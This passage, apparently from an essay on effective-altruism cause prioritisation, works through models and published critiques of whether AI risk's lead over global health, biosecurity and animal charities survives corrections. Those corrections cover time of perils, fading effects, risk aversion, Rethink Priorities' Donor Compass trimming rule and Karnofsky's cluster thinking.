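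In the last row, a civilisation spreads through space in every direction, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. This scenario nearly defeats Thorstad's argument, but it requires the thirtieth century to be worth 27,000 times as much as this one, so the expansion must begin almost at once. If it begins after 5,000 years, humanity has only a 0.5% chance of surviving until then, and the margin drops from 4.5 million to about 24,000.

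If the $100 million cut the risk by a thousandth in every future century as well as this one, the margin would rise only tenfold, to 8,300, because humanity would still face a risk of almost 10% each century.

### If the danger is temporary

Many people who put the risk high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stretch a "time of perils", in which a species has the power to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control that power. If the perils last *N* centuries at risk *r* and the risk then drops permanently to *s*, cutting this century's risk by *f* is worth:

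> *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is always less than *fv*. The rest is the improved chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With the baseline's 10% risk, the formula gives these margins:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century | Later risk one in a million a century |
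|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8,300 | 830,000 | 83 million |
| 10 centuries | 3,700 | 320,000 | 32 million |
| 50 centuries | 880 | 5,600 | 480,000 |
| 100 centuries | 830 | 860 | 3,300 |

The top right cell is the old long-run baseline. Its million centuries are what we would expect if the danger ended within a century and the later risk were one in a million. The large estimate therefore always assumed a brief time of perils, although the simple multiplication hid this assumption.

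Thorstad compares two people to explain why it matters so much how long the risk lasts. One has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can expect a long life after that, so spending heavily on survival makes sense. The other faces the same daily risk for a year and will almost certainly die whatever anyone does.

He doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. He examines three reasons for optimism in *High risk, low reward*.

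Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a huge drop in risk. Even a world government would have a limited effect. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so merging all countries would multiply the number of people each of their governments protects by no more than twenty, while the baseline requires a 100,000-fold fall in risk.

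Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason why the risk could eventually fall toward zero. In his model, as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also direct them toward Earth. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, while real countries would each prefer to let others pay.

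The last reason is space settlement. It protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A small colony on Mars would be very unlikely to stop an AI that had already taken over the Earth.

These objections are persuasive against the claim that ordinary progress will quickly reduce risk. But they don't address the possibility that AI itself might end the danger, which is the reason for expecting lower risk that matters most for AI's rank. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper.

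### What AI would have to do

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists 18 claims that someone might need to accept in order to believe that aligned AI will end the time of perils and open up an enormously valuable future. Five of them describe the protection that AI would have to provide:

- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks, including engineered pandemics and great power wars.
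- It prevents anyone from building a dangerous AI later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through every later version.
- It never falls under the control of people who would misuse it.
- No danger arises that neither people nor AI foresaw.

Any of these could fail. Protection against engineered pathogens might require more surveillance than people would tolerate. AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption but be unable to prevent it. Developers might also have to limit a system's abilities to keep it safe, which would make it less able to protect people.

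Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to give the whole story a low probability, perhaps below 1%. For example, if 18 independent claims each have a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.56%. At 50% each, it is 0.00038%. Multiplying the margin of 83 million by these probabilities gives about 470,000 and 320. A donor who is fairly confident of each claim therefore still gets a huge margin. For a donor who gives each claim a 50% chance, the possibility of lasting safety adds less than the margin of 830 that doesn't depend on it.

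The second figure is too pessimistic for this purpose because several of the 18 claims concern whether AI is dangerous now, which the baseline's 10% already covers. If only the five claims about protection are in doubt, and each independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 3% and the margin is 2.6 million. But the five claims are linked, as the study acknowledges, because an AI that could prevent pandemics and wars could probably stop a rival AI too. This raises the chance that all five are true.

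### How low the risk can go

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* widens the comparison to 20 scenarios by combining four paths of risk (constant, high then low, two dangerous periods, and steadily falling) with five paths for the value of each year. In the longer version on the EA Forum, removing one ten-thousandth of the risk is about 100 million times as valuable in the best scenario as in the worst, even when the protection lasts equally long in both. Much of that spread comes from growth in the value of each year. With one dangerous period, reducing the risk is 11 million times as valuable under cubic growth as under constant value. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing the risk by only about a quarter.

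Rethink Priorities points out that the value is finite in all 20 scenarios, and infers that a tiny credence in one of them can't outweigh the rest. That holds only if the credence is small enough relative to the difference in value. If one scenario is worth 100 million times as much as another, a one-in-a-million chance of the better one still adds 100 times as much expected value as near-certainty of the worse one.

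The study may also understate the best case, because it assumes that the risk never falls below one in 10,000 a year. A reader on the EA Forum calculated that, at that level of risk, humanity would have about a 10^-43 chance of surviving a million years after the danger had passed, which amounts to assuming that no technological civilisation can last. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* raised the same problem about a fixed risk of 0.01% a century.

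Survival is also evidence of safety. Suppose the risk of extinction per century is constant but unknown, and people start by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. They would put the chance of extinction in the next century at one half, but after 99 safe centuries they would put it at about 1%. A donor who expects humanity to learn from its survival in this way shouldn't hold the risk in later centuries fixed at today's estimate.

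### Effects that fade

A project may also fail to make a lasting difference because something later undoes it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the value of the far future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks. He compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic prevention research, which would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives.

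The research benefits the far future only if the difference it makes persists. A later catastrophe could still destroy civilisation, or, if humanity did die out, another intelligent species might eventually take its place, making the extinction matter less. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events and assumes they have a constant probability per year. The expected benefit of the research is the sum, over future years, of the value of civilisation in each year multiplied by the probability that nothing has nullified the difference by then.

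Suppose civilisation produces a constant ten billion years of life every year. The baseline's $100 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving it, which gives:

| Yearly chance that the benefit ends | Average duration | Margin over the health charity |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 100 million years | 83 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 830 |
| 1% | 100 years | 83 |
| 20% | 5 years | 4.2 |

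The second row is close to Thorstad's result, since 0.1% a year is almost 10% a century. The last row describes safety work that delays a catastrophe by only about five years.

The same arithmetic applies to donors who care less about later welfare. Discounting it by 1% a year leaves a margin of about 110, slightly above the 83 in the table because the discount also reduces the value of the child's 60 years. Giving every future person a hundredth of a present person's weight has a much smaller effect, reducing the margin from 83 million to 830,000.

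Tarsney concludes that the case for working on the far future looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and accepts very small probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. For example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the benefit lasts 1,000 years on average and a 1% chance that it lasts 100 million. The expected margin is about 830,000, and 99.9% of it comes from the less likely case. A donor who refuses to act on that case is back to a margin of roughly 830.

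### AI's place among extinction risks

Most of these corrections don't change how extinction risks rank against each other, because preventing extinction by AI saves the same future as preventing extinction by an engineered virus.

Background risk makes a small difference to how causes compare. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity this century and pandemics have a 3% chance. If humanity avoids extinction from AI, it still faces the 3% risk from pandemics, which is smaller than the 10% risk from AI it would face after avoiding extinction from pandemics. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point is therefore worth about 8% more than reducing pandemic risk by the same amount.

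The time of perils could matter much more. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* notes that work on aligning AI is worth less if a nuclear war is coming soon, and more if aligned AI would make that war less likely. Suppose a world that avoids catastrophe has a 10% chance of getting AI that keeps it safe for a million centuries, and otherwise lasts ten centuries. Biosecurity then saves about 100,000 centuries on average for each catastrophe it prevents. If AI safety work prevents its catastrophe by producing that protective AI, it saves the full million centuries, ten times as many. If it only stops a dangerous system from being built, it saves about the same number on average as biosecurity.

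Tarsney's model can lower AI's priority, because some AI catastrophes leave people alive. A reader in the discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* took the model as a reason to give somewhat lower priority to existential risks other than extinction. An AI-backed dictatorship might collapse after a thousand years, but extinction is permanent. If a third of AI's 10% risk comes from regimes that eventually fall, work on AI risk loses up to a third of its long-run value relative to work on preventing a virus that would kill everyone.

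Assuming a shorter future also makes AI's lead over nuclear war in importance smaller than its hundredfold lead in existential risk. If a rescued future lasts only ten centuries, the five billion deaths assumed earlier for a full-scale war count for more by comparison, and AI is about 55 times as important as nuclear war.

Farmed animal work gains the most relative to AI work. At $0.10 per year of human life, AI work produces about 10,000 years per $1,000. Rethink Priorities' estimate for cage-free campaigns was equivalent to 1,132 years per $1,000 with its usual weight for hens and 73 with the low weight, so AI work is ahead by a factor of about nine or 137, respectively. With the usual weight, a tenfold rise in AI safety funding would put cage-free campaigns slightly ahead if returns are logarithmic.

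## Published models that apply several corrections at once

People who doubt AI's lead usually have more than one reason. A donor may distrust the best-case estimates, give the far future less weight, and worry that AI safety has become crowded. Rethink Priorities has published two models that account for several such doubts together. In the newer one, from 2026, the AI fund gets no money in any of the seven worked examples. The money goes to biosecurity and nuclear safety if the donor accepts long shots, and to GiveWell or animal charities if not.

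### Three kinds of risk aversion

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities examined how causes rank when donors dislike risk. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, by her colleague Clatterbuck (2024), describes the three attitudes the research covered. Some donors mainly want to avoid disaster, so they give extra weight to the worst states the world could end up in. Others want to make a difference, so they give extra weight to the chance that their own money achieves nothing or does harm. Ambiguity-averse donors dislike bets whose probabilities nobody knows.

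Duffy applied these attitudes to malaria nets, animal campaigns and four kinds of existential risk project, each either cautious or risky and either "short" or "long". The risky projects are more speculative and more likely to backfire. The effects of the "short" projects last 100 to 1,000 years, and those of the "long" ones 10,000 to 100,000 years. The table shows her logarithmic scores converted into ordinary numbers per $1,000. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

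| Project | No risk aversion | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference | Ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, long, risky | 100,000 | 20,000 | −200,000 | −130,000 |
| Existential risk, long, cautious | 40,000 | 7,900 | −6,300 | 25,000 |
| Existential risk, short, risky | 1,600 | 200 | −2,000 | −1,300 |
| Existential risk, short, cautious | 630 | 79 | −63 | 320 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,300 | 1,300 | 630 | 630 |
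| Malaria nets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

For donors who want to make a difference, the cage-free campaigns rank first and all four existential risk projects are worse than doing nothing. For donors who are averse to ambiguity, the long, cautious project still ranks first and only the risky projects are worse than doing nothing.

In Duffy's table, avoiding the worst reduces the long, risky project's lead over malaria nets from 5,000-fold to 1,000-fold. This result is more surprising, because Clatterbuck says that at first sight this attitude favours work against extinction. She also gives two reasons for caution. A project might backfire and make the worst outcome more likely, which matters most to the donors who fear that outcome most. And extinction may not be the worst outcome, since people could survive for a very long time in misery, for example under an AI dictatorship.

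The large negative scores for making a difference come from how heavily the models weigh harm. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the formula for one version, in which *v* is the size of the effect and *c* sets how cautious the donor is:

> weight of a benefit = 1 ÷ (1 + *v*^*c*)
>
> weight of a harm = 2 − 1 ÷ (1 + *v*^*c*)

With *c* at 0.1, losing 1,000 lives counts five times as much as saving 1,000. Losing 8.2 billion lives counts about 21 times as much as saving them, because the formula gives losses more weight as the stakes rise. A project that could either prevent extinction or cause it is then worth funding only if at least 95% of its possible effects are good. If the harm would be only 30% as large as the benefit, the threshold is 86%. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 cost-effectiveness model, 70% of the AI megaproject's possible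 effects are good, which is below both thresholds.

Duffy's table has no separate row for AI, so a donor has to decide which of the four projects AI work most resembles. Clatterbuck tentatively ranks several kinds of AI work by risk. Governance and safety evaluations look fairly safe to her. Pausing AI development is riskier, because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and designing new kinds of AI agents is riskier still. In biosecurity, protective equipment and air filters do well under every attitude, since they are unlikely to make a pandemic worse and would be useful even if no extreme pandemic occurred.

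### How the 2026 model scores a fund

Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026. The fund uses a model to split donations among other funds, including GiveWell's, three for animals, Sentinel Bio for biosecurity, and Longview's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI. Anyone can run a version of the model with their own assumptions through a quiz called Donor Compass.

Rethink Priorities estimates how much good each fund does per million dollars in each of six periods, from the next five years to everything after 500 years. It then scores the fund under a worldview, which is a set of answers to questions such as how much weight to give a hen's suffering, how much to give each period, and how to treat risk.

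Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* begins with a donor who cares only about people, maximises expected value and multiplies benefits in the six periods by 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The lives GiveWell saves contribute:

> (11,706 × 1) + (910 × 0.95) + (325 × 0.85) + (65 × 0.7) ≈ 12,900 years of life

That is close to the 12,000 years of life that $1 million buys through the baseline's health charity, assuming each child saved would live another 60 years. Counting reduced disability and higher incomes raises GiveWell's score to about 20,000.

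The next table uses the dataset of 31 March 2026. The last column is for a donor with the same values who distrusts the best outcomes and disregards most of their value.

| Fund | Expected value | Best outcomes trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
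| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The first three scores are so high because Rethink Priorities assumes an enormous future. With the baseline's 10^16 future lives of a century each, AI work would produce about 10^12 years of life per million dollars. The AI fund's figure, before the discount for distance in time, is 10^19 times that. In the launch discussion, Duffy says Rethink Priorities largely assumes a time of perils, after which extinction risk falls.

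This donor gives nothing to AI even with $100 million to allocate. The model assigns the money in steps of $10 million and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives more. Biosecurity ends up with $60 million and nuclear work with $40 million. The AI fund's score starts at a tenth of theirs, so it would receive money only after their scores had fallen by about 90%.

### Why trimming turns AI's score negative

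The trimming rule ranks a fund's simulated outcomes from worst to best. Those up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, the weight falls quickly:

> weight = *e*^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (percentile − 97.5))

An outcome at the 98th percentile keeps 22% of its weight, and one at the 99th keeps 1%. Outcomes at or above the 99.9th percentile get no weight.

Suppose a project does nothing in 980 of 1,000 simulations, prevents a catastrophe in 14 and causes one in 6. It does good on average, because it prevents eight more catastrophes than it causes. But the 14 good outcomes are the top 1.4%, so trimming removes nearly all their value while the six bad ones still count in full. The net number of catastrophes prevented therefore falls from eight to about minus six.

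Rethink Priorities instead attributes the negative scores to the model treating the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. In the example, however, the most likely outcome is no effect, and the score is negative because the rule removes rare successes but keeps rare disasters. If the rule also removed the worst 2.5% of outcomes, the project would score zero, which is still below GiveWell but would no longer rate the project as harmful.

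The higher of the AI fund's two scores, its expected value, is a small difference between two large numbers. If trimming removes everything that the best 2.5% of outcomes contribute, the rest contribute about −2.65 × 10^31, so the best 2.5% must contribute about +2.76 × 10^31. If those benefits were 4% smaller, even a donor who doesn't mind risk would expect the AI fund to do net harm. If they were 37% larger, the fund would overtake biosecurity. Biosecurity's score is much less sensitive, since its benefits would have to shrink by about 96% before it turned negative.

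The AI fund's third place among the catastrophic risk funds is therefore weak evidence that AI work does less good than the work of the other two funds. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in the split among these funds than in the rest of the allocation, partly because nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and small changes in the shares can move a lot of money.

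For the baseline grant, trimming gives the same answer as using medians, even though it affects only 2.5% of outcomes. The $100 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, so its whole benefit lies in the top 0.01% of outcomes, which trimming gives zero weight. AI's margin over the health charity falls from 41 to nothing, and counting 10^16 future people doesn't restore it. Rethink Priorities admits that the 2.5% cutoff is a judgment call and that a different cutoff would have produced other results.

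### How a 20% credence takes the whole budget

Few donors are certain how they should treat risk. A donor might assign each view a credence, or probability of being right, such as 80% for the view that trims the best outcomes and 20% for the view that uses expected value without adjustment.

One way to combine the views is to let each spend its share. The sceptical view gives $8 million of a $10 million budget to GiveWell, and the risk-neutral view gives $2 million to biosecurity. Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the views and gives the money to the fund with the highest average:

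> biosecurity: 0.2 × (1.12 × 10^31) + 0.8 × (−5.18 × 10^29) ≈ 1.8 × 10^30
>
> AI: 0.2 × (1.10 × 10^30) + 0.8 × (−2.71 × 10^31) ≈ −2.1 × 10^31
>
> GiveWell: 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796 ≈ 19,800

Biosecurity gets all $10 million, although the donor has only 20% credence in the risk-neutral view that favours it. Its score under that view is so large that a fifth of it is still astronomical. Rethink Priorities concludes that the donor's 80% credence in the sceptical view makes no practical difference, because that view's scores are only around 10,000. This is true of the sceptical view's score for GiveWell, but its score for biosecurity is hugely negative. If the donor's credence in the risk-neutral view fell below about 4.4%, biosecurity's average score would also be negative and GiveWell would get all the money.

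AI fares much worse under this method. Its expected value is positive, but its trimmed score is negative and 25 times as large in magnitude. Its average therefore beats GiveWell's only if the donor is at least 96% confident in the risk-neutral view.

Averaging also assumes that a point on one view's scale is worth the same as a point on another's, which is hard to justify when the scales differ by 26 orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* instead prioritises bargaining methods, in which worldviews act like delegates negotiating over a shared budget. In Nash bargaining, the best-known of these methods, the delegates choose the split that maximises the product of their gains. Multiplying one delegate's scores by a trillion multiplies that product by a trillion for every possible split, so the delegates still choose the same one.

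The last worked example divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews in proportion to the credence given to each. Longtermists get 45% and fund biosecurity and nuclear work, animal advocates get 40% and fund animal charities, and GiveWell's supporters get the remaining 15%. The resulting portfolio includes no money for AI.

### The allocation at launch

Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews and nine ways of combining them for its own fund. It ran each method separately on an assumed budget of $200 million, then averaged the nine allocations, giving more weight to the methods it trusted more. Five of the worldviews, with 30% of the credence, ignore everything more than 100 years away. A commenter on the launch announcement put animal welfare's share at 46%.

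The same commenter doubted that so much money should go to ordinary animal projects when AI might soon make them irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already takes 40% off the value of every fund that doesn't work on AI, to allow for both extinction and wasted effort. He based the 40% on informal conversations with several people, including some at AI companies, and on his own judgment. He hoped to replace it with a better estimate, perhaps from a formal survey.

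Davis also said that raising the discount to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI. In the baseline, a 40% discount on the health charity would raise AI's margin from 41 to 68, and a 90% discount would raise it to 410. But the March scores suggest two reasons why Rethink Priorities' allocation barely responds. Taking 90% off biosecurity's expected value leaves 1.12 × 10^30, still slightly more than the AI fund's 1.10 × 10^30. The AI fund also gets no money under worldviews that give it a negative score, however little the alternatives achieve. The higher discount reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because it also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

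Rethink Priorities gives three reasons for not putting all the money into AI: many AI projects are speculative, malaria nets help people today, and even slight risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours spreading the money around. Only the third reason adds much, because an expected value already includes the chance that a project fails, and an AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive today.

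The fund's first round of grants, a little over $700,000, followed the recommended split.

### Changes since the launch

Rethink Priorities keeps a public log of changes to its model and revises the split as the model changes. Its *Methodology* describes a later version that combines worldviews in six ways instead of nine. Several other changes in that version affect AI's position.

Donors can now set a separate AI multiplier for each fund. A multiplier below 1 means that advances in AI will make the fund less useful, and one above 1 means they will make it more useful. The model accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's work short. Separate multipliers let a donor treat biosecurity differently from animal welfare, a possibility Davis had raised at the launch. Some AI catastrophes would involve engineered pathogens, so stockpiles of protective equipment might also reduce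 AI risk.

The new version also has separate settings for distrust of extreme estimates and dislike of risk, so someone who thinks analysts exaggerate the best cases can trim them without also penalising a project for its chance of failure. Two more settings replace the old time discounts. One allows for effects that fade or a future smaller than assumed, and the other for the possibility that nobody can tell whether an action's distant effects are good or bad.

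Rethink Priorities says it is preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis. For now, it reports that beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and doubts about predicting the far future matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness.

### Criticisms and replies

Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch, worried about who had built the model because it contains perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. He had asked the chatbot Claude to review the research team's past work, and it reported that half the team had been strong advocates for animals and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health.

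Davis answered that Claude had looked at the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and the health team had commented on the assumptions. Davis had also heard some people who work on catastrophic risks complain that Rethink Priorities was too friendly to animals, while some in animal welfare and some in global health each thought it favoured the other two fields. He asked critics to point to specific inputs, since Rethink Priorities publishes them. Laing replied that economists as good as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often reached opposite conclusions, and that nobody can compare results because no second group is doing this work.

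Some of the inputs are guesses. To estimate how many hens a dollar of cage-free campaigning helps, Rethink Priorities averaged two figures for The Humane League, a charity that runs such campaigns. One was about 11, with a range from 2 to 44, from Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities. The other was 2, from the charity's own report. Duffy multiplied the 2 by 6 to 15 because the report left out the benefit of making companies act sooner. She then cut the product by 70%, which she called a rough guess, because the next dollar probably achieves less than past ones did. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar, and would have been about 17 without the 70% cut.

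A commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the evaluators' figure is also an average of past spending and should probably be cut too. If it were also cut by 70%, the combined estimate would fall to about 5 hens. Whether to make this cut matters to a donor deciding between hens and malaria nets, but not to one comparing the estimate with scores of 10^30.

Grilo also objected that the model leaves out indirect effects. Cage-free farming changes how much feed hens eat, which affects how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live there. He estimated that the effect on these insects could be much larger than the effect on the hens, but didn't know whether it was good or bad. Duffy replied that researchers have no settled way to estimate such effects, but do have frameworks for extinction and mostly agree that preventing it would be good. Rethink Priorities plans to add indirect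 effects later.

For AI, the missing effects include how grants affect one another. Rethink Priorities notes that one badly handled policy campaign can harm other groups lobbying the same government, and thinks this may matter most for AI funders.

Users may also misread Donor Compass. One user and a colleague couldn't understand the slider for how much priority AI risk should get over other causes. Rethink Priorities defines 0% as no adjustment, but someone answering quickly could take it to mean that AI risk doesn't matter.

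### Several corrections to the baseline

The baseline is simple enough to show what happens when corrections accumulate. Suppose a donor lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1.6%, Froolow's geometric mean, and also accepts that the field is ten times as large as the original guess about tractability assumed. With logarithmic returns, AI's margin over the health charity becomes:

> living people only: 41 × 0.16 ÷ 10 = 0.66
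>
> with future people: 50 million × 0.16 ÷ 10 = 800,000

With both corrections, and counting only people alive now, AI work costs about $7,600 per expected life saved and falls behind the health charity. It would stay ahead by a margin of 6.6 with only the lower risk, or 4.1 with only the larger field. To prefer AI work to the cage-free campaign, a donor would have to value one human life above getting about 91,000 hens out of cages. If future people count, AI work remains far ahead of the health charity.

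Both corrections are harsh, because the 1.6% is too low for a donor who has to act now and the tenfold growth applies only to estimates made when the field was small. Other defensible choices give different answers.

| Risk of catastrophe | Growth of the field | Margin, living people | Margin, with future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | tenfold | 0.16 | 190,000 |
| 1.6% (Froolow's geometric mean) | tenfold | 0.66 | 800,000 |
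| 5% (median AI researcher) | tenfold | 2.1 | 2.5 million |
| 9.65% (arithmetic mean of Froolow's forecasts) | tenfold | 4.0 | 4.8 million |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | fourfold | 5.1 | 6.3 million |

Corrections can't always be multiplied like this. In Thorstad's model, every century carries the same risk, and AI's margin is 830 whatever that risk is, provided $100 million still removes a thousandth of it. Lowering the risk to 1.6% therefore doesn't change the margin, but the larger field divides it by ten, leaving 83. Multiplying 830 by both corrections would give 13, about a sixth of the correct figure.

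Shrinkage isn't a simple multiplier either, because its effect depends on the prior. If AI's margin starts at 0.66, shrinking toward the wider prior from the earlier worked example and comparing means raises it to about 1.1, because that prior has a mean above the health charity and so pulls a low estimate upward. Using the narrower prior lowers the margin to 0.34.

### One doubt counted several times

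Medians, shrinkage and trimming all reduce the weight of rare, very good outcomes. A donor who uses all three may be responding to a single worry, that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

Suppose a donor starts with AI's margin of 41 for living people and worries only that the estimate is unreliable. Shrinking the estimate with the wider prior and comparing means lowers the margin to 3.9. If the donor then applies Rethink Priorities' trimming rule to the remaining uncertainty about each charity's average effect, the margin falls to about 2.3. Using the median instead gives 0.77, and AI loses its lead. But the donor has learned nothing new about AI since the first step, and that step had already discounted the estimate for being unreliable.

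Starting from 1.6% makes the problem worse, because Froolow's geometric mean has already penalised the same high values.

How much other people spend on safety doesn't depend on how noisy a forecast is, so a donor can combine the correction for crowding with one correction for unreliable estimates. With a 5% risk, a field four times as large, and shrinkage toward the wider prior, AI's margin for living people is about 2, or about 0.4 with the narrower prior.

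Dislike of risk is a preference about gambles, so no new evidence would show it to be mistaken. A donor can dislike risk and also distrust the estimates. But the *Data Viewer* guide describes a "combined" profile that trims the best outcomes and multiplies harms by five. Anyone who chooses it should check that the estimates haven't already been adjusted for optimism.

The corrections also have to apply to the other risks AI is ranked against. Ord puts the chance that engineered pandemics end humanity this century at 3%. A 10% risk from AI is more than three times that, while a 1.6% risk is about half. But Ord's 3% is one person's estimate, and nobody has put it through the kind of simulation and averaging that produced the 1.6%.

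## Informal arguments that the ranking is or is not robust

Few people decide whether to prioritize AI risk by running a model like Donor Compass. They more often rely on a short argument, such as that AI's lead is too large for any correction to remove, or that a cause that wins under every set of values must be winning because of bias. Most of these arguments are partly true, but they usually prove less than their proponents think.

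### "The lead is too large to remove"

People who think the ranking is safe often reason like this:

1. AI's estimated lead over other causes is enormous.
2. Plausible corrections are much smaller than that lead.
3. Corrections smaller than the lead can't change the order.

The last step is simple arithmetic, but the first premise is true only of some comparisons. AI's lead of about 50 million over the health charity depends on counting future people. Without them, the lead is 41, and two harsh corrections together overturned it. AI never had an enormous lead over biosecurity, because stopping an extinction-level virus saves the same future. The argument therefore works only if the future is vast and the rival cause does nothing to protect it. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that AI will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad, and explicitly limits its case to people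 who give the far future great weight.

Carl Shulman doubted that estimates should ignore ordinary charities' effects on the far future. In a comment on GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he wrote that extreme gaps between causes often appear because people consider the largest possible gains from some causes but not others. Suppose $100 million spent on malaria raises humanity's chance of long-run survival by one in a million, perhaps because healthier countries are more stable. The baseline assumes an effect 100 times as large for AI work, so AI would lead by a factor of about 100 instead of 50 million. Nobody knows whether malaria work has an effect that large, or even a positive one. Karnofsky, who wrote the GiveWell post, agreed that such comparisons would narrow the gaps between causes, but warned that guesses about these indirect effects are uncertain enough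 to swamp everything else in the estimate.

The second premise is weak too. The lead of 50 million comes mostly from one guess about the size of the future, so one mistake can remove most of it. Thorstad's assumption that the risk stays at 10% a century alone reduces the lead to 830.

### "The corrections hit every cause"

Another defence of the ranking is that whatever lowers AI's score also lowers its rivals' scores. This is mostly true for pandemics and nuclear war, where the benefits are also rare and hard to measure, but mostly false for malaria nets.

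Karnofsky imagines a donor adjusting the estimates for two charities, one that vaccinates children and one that does research that might help people colonise space. The donor halves the vaccine charity's estimate twice, once for understated costs and once for doubts about its staff. The donor cuts the space charity's estimate four times, by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for weaker staff, 80% for less support from experts and 95% for a poor record among similar charities. This leaves the vaccine charity with a quarter of its original estimate and the space charity with 1/8,000 of its own, so the space charity's lead shrinks by a factor of 2,000.

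If a donor treated AI and the health charity this way, work on AI risk would do about 2% as much good as the health charity for people alive now, but 25,000 times as much with future people included. The space charity in Karnofsky's example also comes out ahead after all the cuts, and he thinks a method that allows this is a poor way to make the final choice.

### Limiting what one calculation can decide

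Karnofsky calls the donor's method sequence thinking. A person using it makes a best guess on every question, combines the guesses in one model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, works out what each implies, and limits the weight of any that seem unreliable. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another then counts for no more than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times better. If a donor caps each uncertain argument at a factor of ten, AI's margins of 41 and 50 million have the same influence.

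Karnofsky gives several reasons for the cap. One is that a single bad estimate can badly distort the result of multiplying many probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, from ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If the right probability for one of them were one in 100,000, that result would be 65,000 times too high. Karnofsky also points out that good forecasting systems average several models. He adds that a drunk person who has reasoned his way to jumping off something high should distrust the reasoning, however large the promised benefit.

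The cap can easily change where AI ranks. A donor might give some weight to the expected-value calculation and more to GiveWell's trials, the good record of vaccination and bed-net programmes, and the poor record of people who predicted the end of the world. The health charity could then rank above AI even though the donor found no mistake in the case for AI.

Robert Wiblin, another commenter, objected with a hypothetical case in which people choosing between a space charity and an ordinary one think the solar system is all there is, until astronomers discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger. If the space charity already had the top score for potential impact, the discovery wouldn't change a cluster thinker's decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought that even an ideal reasoner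 who maximised expected value might not change their decision after such a discovery.

Nick Beckstead, who had worked at GiveWell, found a related problem in Karnofsky's formal version. It weights each model by the inverse square of its uncertainty. Suppose one model puts a project's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another at 10,000, give or take 100. Then:

> (1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

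The answer is close to 1,000, although the second model assigns almost all its probability to a far higher value. Beckstead also worried that someone with ten reasons for a view can lose one argument after another without changing their mind. Helen Toner shared this concern, and Karnofsky admitted he often can't tell a well-founded cluster of reasons from a rationalisation.

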